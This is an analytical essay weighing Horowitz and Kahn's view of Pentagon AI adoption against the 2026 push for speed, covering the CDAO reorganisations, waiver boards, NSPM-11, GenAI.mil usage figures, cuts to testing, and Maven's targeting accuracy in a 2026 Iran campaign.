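The CDAO absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was created in 2018. Horowitz and Kahn supported the change in March 2022, in *Why DoD's New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence Should Enhance National Defense*. The old centre had too many jobs and no authority to make the services adopt AI. The new office would bring AI together with the data it needs. They thought the Pentagon should expect to experiment with its organization as it does with technology. They also saw a risk that, without an independent centre, attention to AI could decline under leaders who cared less about it.

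In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO into the Research and Engineering office, which had been its equal. Radha Iyengar Plumb, a former head of the CDAO, and Horowitz objected within about a week in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025). They argued that the move would signal to the military that AI was still a research project and send the CDAO's work through the normal, slow administrative and budget process. Pentagon officials said that the move would add no layers of review and would help the department make a uniform "AI-first push".

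If Research and Engineering is suited to invention and incubation, while the CDAO exists to get finished tools into use, Horowitz's objection is compatible with his 2022 view that Research and Engineering should coordinate innovation. Neither article states this distinction, but Plumb and Horowitz write that the Pentagon created the CDAO to turn stalled prototypes into working tools.

Plumb and Horowitz's main example of success is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme to help commanders make sense of data from all the services and act on it faster. The CDAO led its development, with military users working directly with engineers and senior officials. The programme reached minimum viable capability, a first version good enough to use, in 18 months, and global deployment followed six months later. Plumb and Horowitz attribute the speed to changing the technology and the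 working process together, as adoption-capacity theory would predict.

However, they were judging their own administration's work. They call the programme's tools validated and accurate but give no error rates or test results, so the example is better evidence of speed than of safety.

They also call the choice between faster adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy", because the Pentagon already has rules on human oversight and accountability. The 2022 article likewise said that the military could be both safe and fast, but it treated hasty implementation as a real danger. By 2025 the emphasis had moved towards the harm from delay. Oversight rules help only if someone has the time and staff to apply them, and both are scarce when a system goes from a first version to worldwide use in six months.

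Plumb and Horowitz made the wider case in a Foreign Affairs essay, "What America Gets Wrong About the AI Race". Horowitz summarized it in his Council on Foreign Relations interview, saying the United States could have the best models in the world and gain nothing if its military and intelligence agencies were slow to adopt them. He gave the Pentagon a "C+ to B-" for its speed in adopting new technology. He was pleased, though, that a large budget law in 2025 included money for testing and evaluating AI, which he had wanted when he was in government.

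In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), Horowitz and Kahn wrote about a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible military use of AI. About sixty countries had endorsed the documents from each of the two earlier summits, but only 35 endorsed the new one, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The documents are not binding and typically contain basic commitments, such as using AI in line with international humanitarian law.

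Horowitz and Kahn feared that diplomats would write rules with little connection to the real technology, while militaries fielded AI under patchy policies and learned nothing from each other's experience. They did not ask anyone to slow down, but they wanted middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain to continue the summits even if the United States and China stayed away. Their concern shows a limit of the 2022 plan, because careful testing by the Pentagon does nothing to prevent a crisis that begins with another country's untested system.

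## Rival views and the evidence from the Pentagon's AI expansion

### The case for waiving barriers

The Pentagon's current leaders agree with Horowitz and Kahn that adoption is the main problem, but they want to speed up implementation as well as invention and incubation. Their plan is the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, issued on 9 January. He told the military to become "AI-first" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend.

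Commercial models improve every few months. If the Pentagon takes a year to approve one, its staff will always be using tools that the public has already replaced, and an enemy who accepts more risk may have better ones. An official who blocks a bad tool gets credit for caution, but nobody is held responsible when a good tool arrives too late. Hegseth therefore wants the department to change how it treats obstacles to data sharing, testing and contracting. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as calling for them to be treated as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

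His main orders were these:

- A Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
- The CDAO must arrange with AI companies to have their latest models in use within 30 days of public release.
- Users must carry out a first demonstration of each of seven "pace-setting projects", on subjects from drone swarms to office software, within six months.
- Anyone who refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.
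- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

Horowitz and colleagues had asked for some of this in 2022, including shared data, more experiments and a CDAO with real authority. Hegseth also told each service to name someone to develop AI tools alongside new ways of fighting, which is close to what adoption-capacity theory would recommend. The disagreement is about testing, which Hegseth listed as one of the "blockers", along with contracting and hiring.

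President Trump reinforced the policy on 5 June with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also covers the intelligence agencies and replaces a memorandum from President Biden. It directs agencies to give staff the most advanced models "without delay". But one of its four pillars is assurance, which requires agencies to have testing and evidence that a system is reliable, controllable and lawful in its intended use.

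Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the memorandum a decisive shift from caution to speed. In his half of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a joint commentary with Nguyen, Horowitz found "more continuity than change" in it. The memorandum's text supports Horowitz, since it keeps commanders accountable and requires testing. Small Wars Journal may still prove right about how agencies apply it.

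### The case for building capacity

Kane and Chaudhry think it was right to remove many of the old barriers. But they object that the board can't fix shortages by waiving rules, and they describe five shortages.

| Shortage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Staff | A security clearance takes most of a year before a new engineer can do useful work |
| Computing | Accrediting a Pentagon-owned facility takes 6 to 18 months, and over two years if it is classified or complex |
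| Data | Contracts often leave the Pentagon without the right to train AI on data from its own operations |
| Evaluation | The Pentagon relies on benchmarks that the sellers provide |
| Authority to operate | Certifying that one system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months |

Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, shares the worry about computing. He said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

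Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, takes a wider view in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. He uses the case of autonomous drones to identify eight overlapping bottlenecks: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. He builds on Horowitz's theory, and his best example closely resembles Horowitz's history of the aircraft carrier.

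In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache helicopters. The commander of an aviation brigade that took part said missions succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent when the aircraft worked alone. The task force kept changing its equipment and methods, and it treated drones as combat power in their own right. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the ageing Shadow drone, but used the drones mainly to extend the helicopter pilots' view. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army still kept the scheme until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for persevering with it.

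The Army did this because of its habits and promotion system. No rule required it, and the Army had the drones, crews and money. Neither the Barrier Removal Board nor a larger staff would therefore have been enough.

The technical bottleneck Steckler describes is harder to reconcile with Horowitz and Kahn's argument. The best object-detection models that can run on small devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and models that can reason about a scene are too slow for combat. Adoption may be the Pentagon's problem with office software, but some of the technology for autonomous drones has yet to be invented.

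### The case for keeping safeguards

Some of what Hegseth calls blockers may be the only checks from outside a programme on whether a system works and whom it might hurt. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) argue that many claims about military AI remain untested. The Pentagon has meanwhile cut back its testing of major weapons and its work on civilian harm. Sellers keep much of their technology secret, so even the Pentagon may lack the data to check it. Industry leaders also have a growing say in the rules for testing their own products.

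Buying unproven technology is also expensive. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. Microsoft never produced an effective prototype, and the Army later moved the contract to Anduril.

Civil liberties are a separate concern. Maven, which once analysed drone video, now also draws on phone locations and social media. Defence agencies buy some such data from commercial brokers, and Toh and Ayoub argue that the government should need a warrant for much of the data about Americans. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance, but EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

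The question of who decides what is lawful became urgent when Anthropic refused to drop two contract limits that barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 then required agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues in his half of the commentary that Congress should set such limits, because neither a company nor the executive branch should set them alone.

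Horowitz is closer to the Brennan Center here than to Hegseth. He supports human accountability but doubts that people will trust this White House to enforce it, and he wants Congress to provide oversight. He also questions how the country benefits from losing access to one of its leading AI companies.

The argument for safeguards is much stronger for some rules than for others. Testing whether Maven can tell a lorry from a missile launcher protects civilians, while an authority to operate mostly protects the network. Repeating that review for each service that wants the same software adds almost no protection.

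### Rules or capacity

Getting an authority to operate takes a long time partly because reviewers must examine one fixed version of a system, which the company has often replaced by the time they finish. Kane and Chaudhry want provisional approval for fast-changing models, with continuous monitoring afterwards. But Congress has already provided for continuous authorization and for services to accept each other's reviews, and by mid-2026 these changes had done little by themselves. In a survey of Pentagon decision-makers at that time, none reported an authorization in under six months, and accepting another service's review often still meant redoing it.

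The cuts to testing are harder to defend as removing barriers. In May 2025 Hegseth cut about half the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. He gave the office seven days to make the cut, and it has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The CDAO's Responsible AI Office began writing clearer test procedures in spring 2026 and then lost staff too. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but by August the deadlines had passed and the Pentagon had created none of them.

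The pace-setting projects were supposed to prove that Hegseth's approach worked. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and hadn't explained what had happened. Six months of waivers were evidently not enough to meet the deadline. But missing it doesn't show what was lacking, and the schedule may have been too ambitious.

Replicator, a Biden-era plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, is good evidence for Hegseth's view. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason for the shortfall. The military services provided the money and insisted on using their existing contracts, and two separate offices managed the purchase of a single armed drone.

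Horowitz and Kahn can accept both explanations. Organizational capital includes the capacity to change rules and to train and promote people, and they asked for both in their 2022 article. Their position is reasonable but hard to refute, because almost any delay fits it. The Pentagon could test the two explanations by recording how long each tool takes to reach users after the board grants a waiver, and whether the receiving office has its own engineers and testers. If poorly staffed offices speed up as much as the others, rules were the main obstacle.

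### What user counts measure

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial AI models, is the strongest evidence for simply pushing ahead. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that 1.5 million people were using it, whereas the department had only 80,000 AI users in December 2025. He said the rules had been unclear, "so we just blew through that" (DefenseScoop, 2026). A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that the launch was so abrupt that people in the official's office wondered whether hackers had sent the announcement.

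Growth then slowed. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported that the total had almost reached 1.7 million by the start of July, and James Mazol, a senior research official, still gave 1.7 million on 22 September. Two days later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a much higher weekly figure from another senior official. Weekly users can't outnumber total users, so either one number was out of date or the officials were counting different things.

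The starting point is also uncertain, because Michael dates the 80,000 figure to December 2025, while Mazol dates it to the start of Trump's second term, when staff relied on models the military had built itself.

Few users seem to depend on the platform. Michael spoke of 1.5 million people using AI "every day", but in September Mazol said about 500,000 used it near-daily, or one in six of the department's three million personnel. In May the platform had 1.3 million users and had handled 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user in more than five months.

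There is even less evidence of results. Michael said that AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours when staff would have needed 200. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, points out that nobody has shown whether the work is good. Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, the total would equal the annual work of about 135 people, which is welcome but tiny for a department of this size. The Pentagon also claims on the Department of War's AI website that users have cut many tasks from months to days, though this would be much stronger evidence if someone had measured the time saved.

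The number of users is a poor measure of military adoption by Horowitz's standard. The Royal Navy, for example, had plenty of aircraft when it was using them to spot targets for battleships. GenAI.mil could still succeed as office software, since drafting reports faster doesn't require new doctrine. Wide use may also prepare people for larger changes, although Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggests that a little familiarity can make people trust AI too much.

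Hegseth ordered the CDAO to measure both usage and the effect on missions. A fair test would be to give similar offices the same task, let only some of them use GenAI.mil, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing which offices had used it.

### Testing models that keep changing

The Department of War announced its partnership with OpenAI in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, about two months after GenAI.mil opened. In June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the platform in early July. It arrived on 31 August after "months of security testing", according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Adding a new supplier is harder than updating a model already in place, so this isn't a direct failure to meet the 30-day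 target. But ChatGPT arrived more than six months after the partnership was announced, and only for unclassified work.

Testing a system only once, before it enters service, also makes less sense when its model changes every few months. Hegseth's answer is continuous experimentation in the field, with operators reporting back within days. That merges incubation with implementation, but Horowitz and colleagues wanted to treat the two differently.

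Their advice can still work if the careful phase applies to each use of AI rather than to each model. A unit could keep its current model while testers try the new one on the same task, and switch only when the new one does at least as well. NSPM-11 helps because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon could then decide when an update reaches a targeting team, even if office staff get it immediately.

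Kane and Chaudhry complain that NSPM-11 made no office responsible for assurance. This is slightly unfair, since the memorandum gave the Pentagon, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods. But Kane and Chaudhry are right that it directed no funding to the work, and written methods are of little use without people to apply them. They want faster security approval but no relaxation of the separate check on whether a model does its job, which seems the best available compromise.

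Testers could find out how much retesting the Pentagon needs by giving successive versions of a model the same military tasks, including some that earlier versions got right. Thirty days may be enough if new versions rarely fail where old ones succeeded. If such failures are common, the deadline is unsafe for targeting, even if it works well for paperwork.

### Delay or error

In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US forces made 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Steckler quotes an intelligence official who said that older image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

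The last public figures on Maven's accuracy are from 2024. In tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody can tell how many of its identifications in Iran were right. The 2024 figures are probably a poor guide to the performance of Claude, which was added to the system later. They also compare Maven with analysts working without it, whereas the military uses the two together. Analysts using Maven might do better than either alone, or they might be too rushed to check its results. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that such software narrows the choices before a commander begins to judge them.

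Kane and Chaudhry cite an Israeli case reported by +972 Magazine. A system called Lavender marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at 10 per cent, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

The worst known error in the Iran campaign was a US strike on a school that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and unconnected databases rather than a discrete mistake by AI. Supporters and critics of faster adoption can both cite this evidence. Better-connected data, which Horowitz and colleagues recommended in 2022, might have prevented the strike, so slow adoption may have led to deaths. But faster targeting also gives people less time to notice that a record is out of date.

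The benefit of so much speed is also uncertain. Steckler finds that faster strikes led to no strategic success in Iran. The 13,000 strikes also average only about 340 a day, far below the 5,000 targets that Maven could reportedly process. Finding targets probably no longer limited the campaign, at least after the first days. If so, commanders could have spent longer checking fixed targets, such as buildings, with little military disadvantage. But for missile launchers that move within minutes, delay may well be the greater danger.

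Horowitz and Kahn's general view that slowness is the larger risk doesn't justify Maven's pace in Iran, because under the 2022 article's rule, a system that helps choose targets in a war is in the phase that calls for the most care. The Pentagon could learn more by giving independent analysts a sample of Maven's identifications from the campaign, with later imagery and the time operators spent on each one. The analysts could then estimate how many errors people caught and how many more they would have caught with another few minutes.
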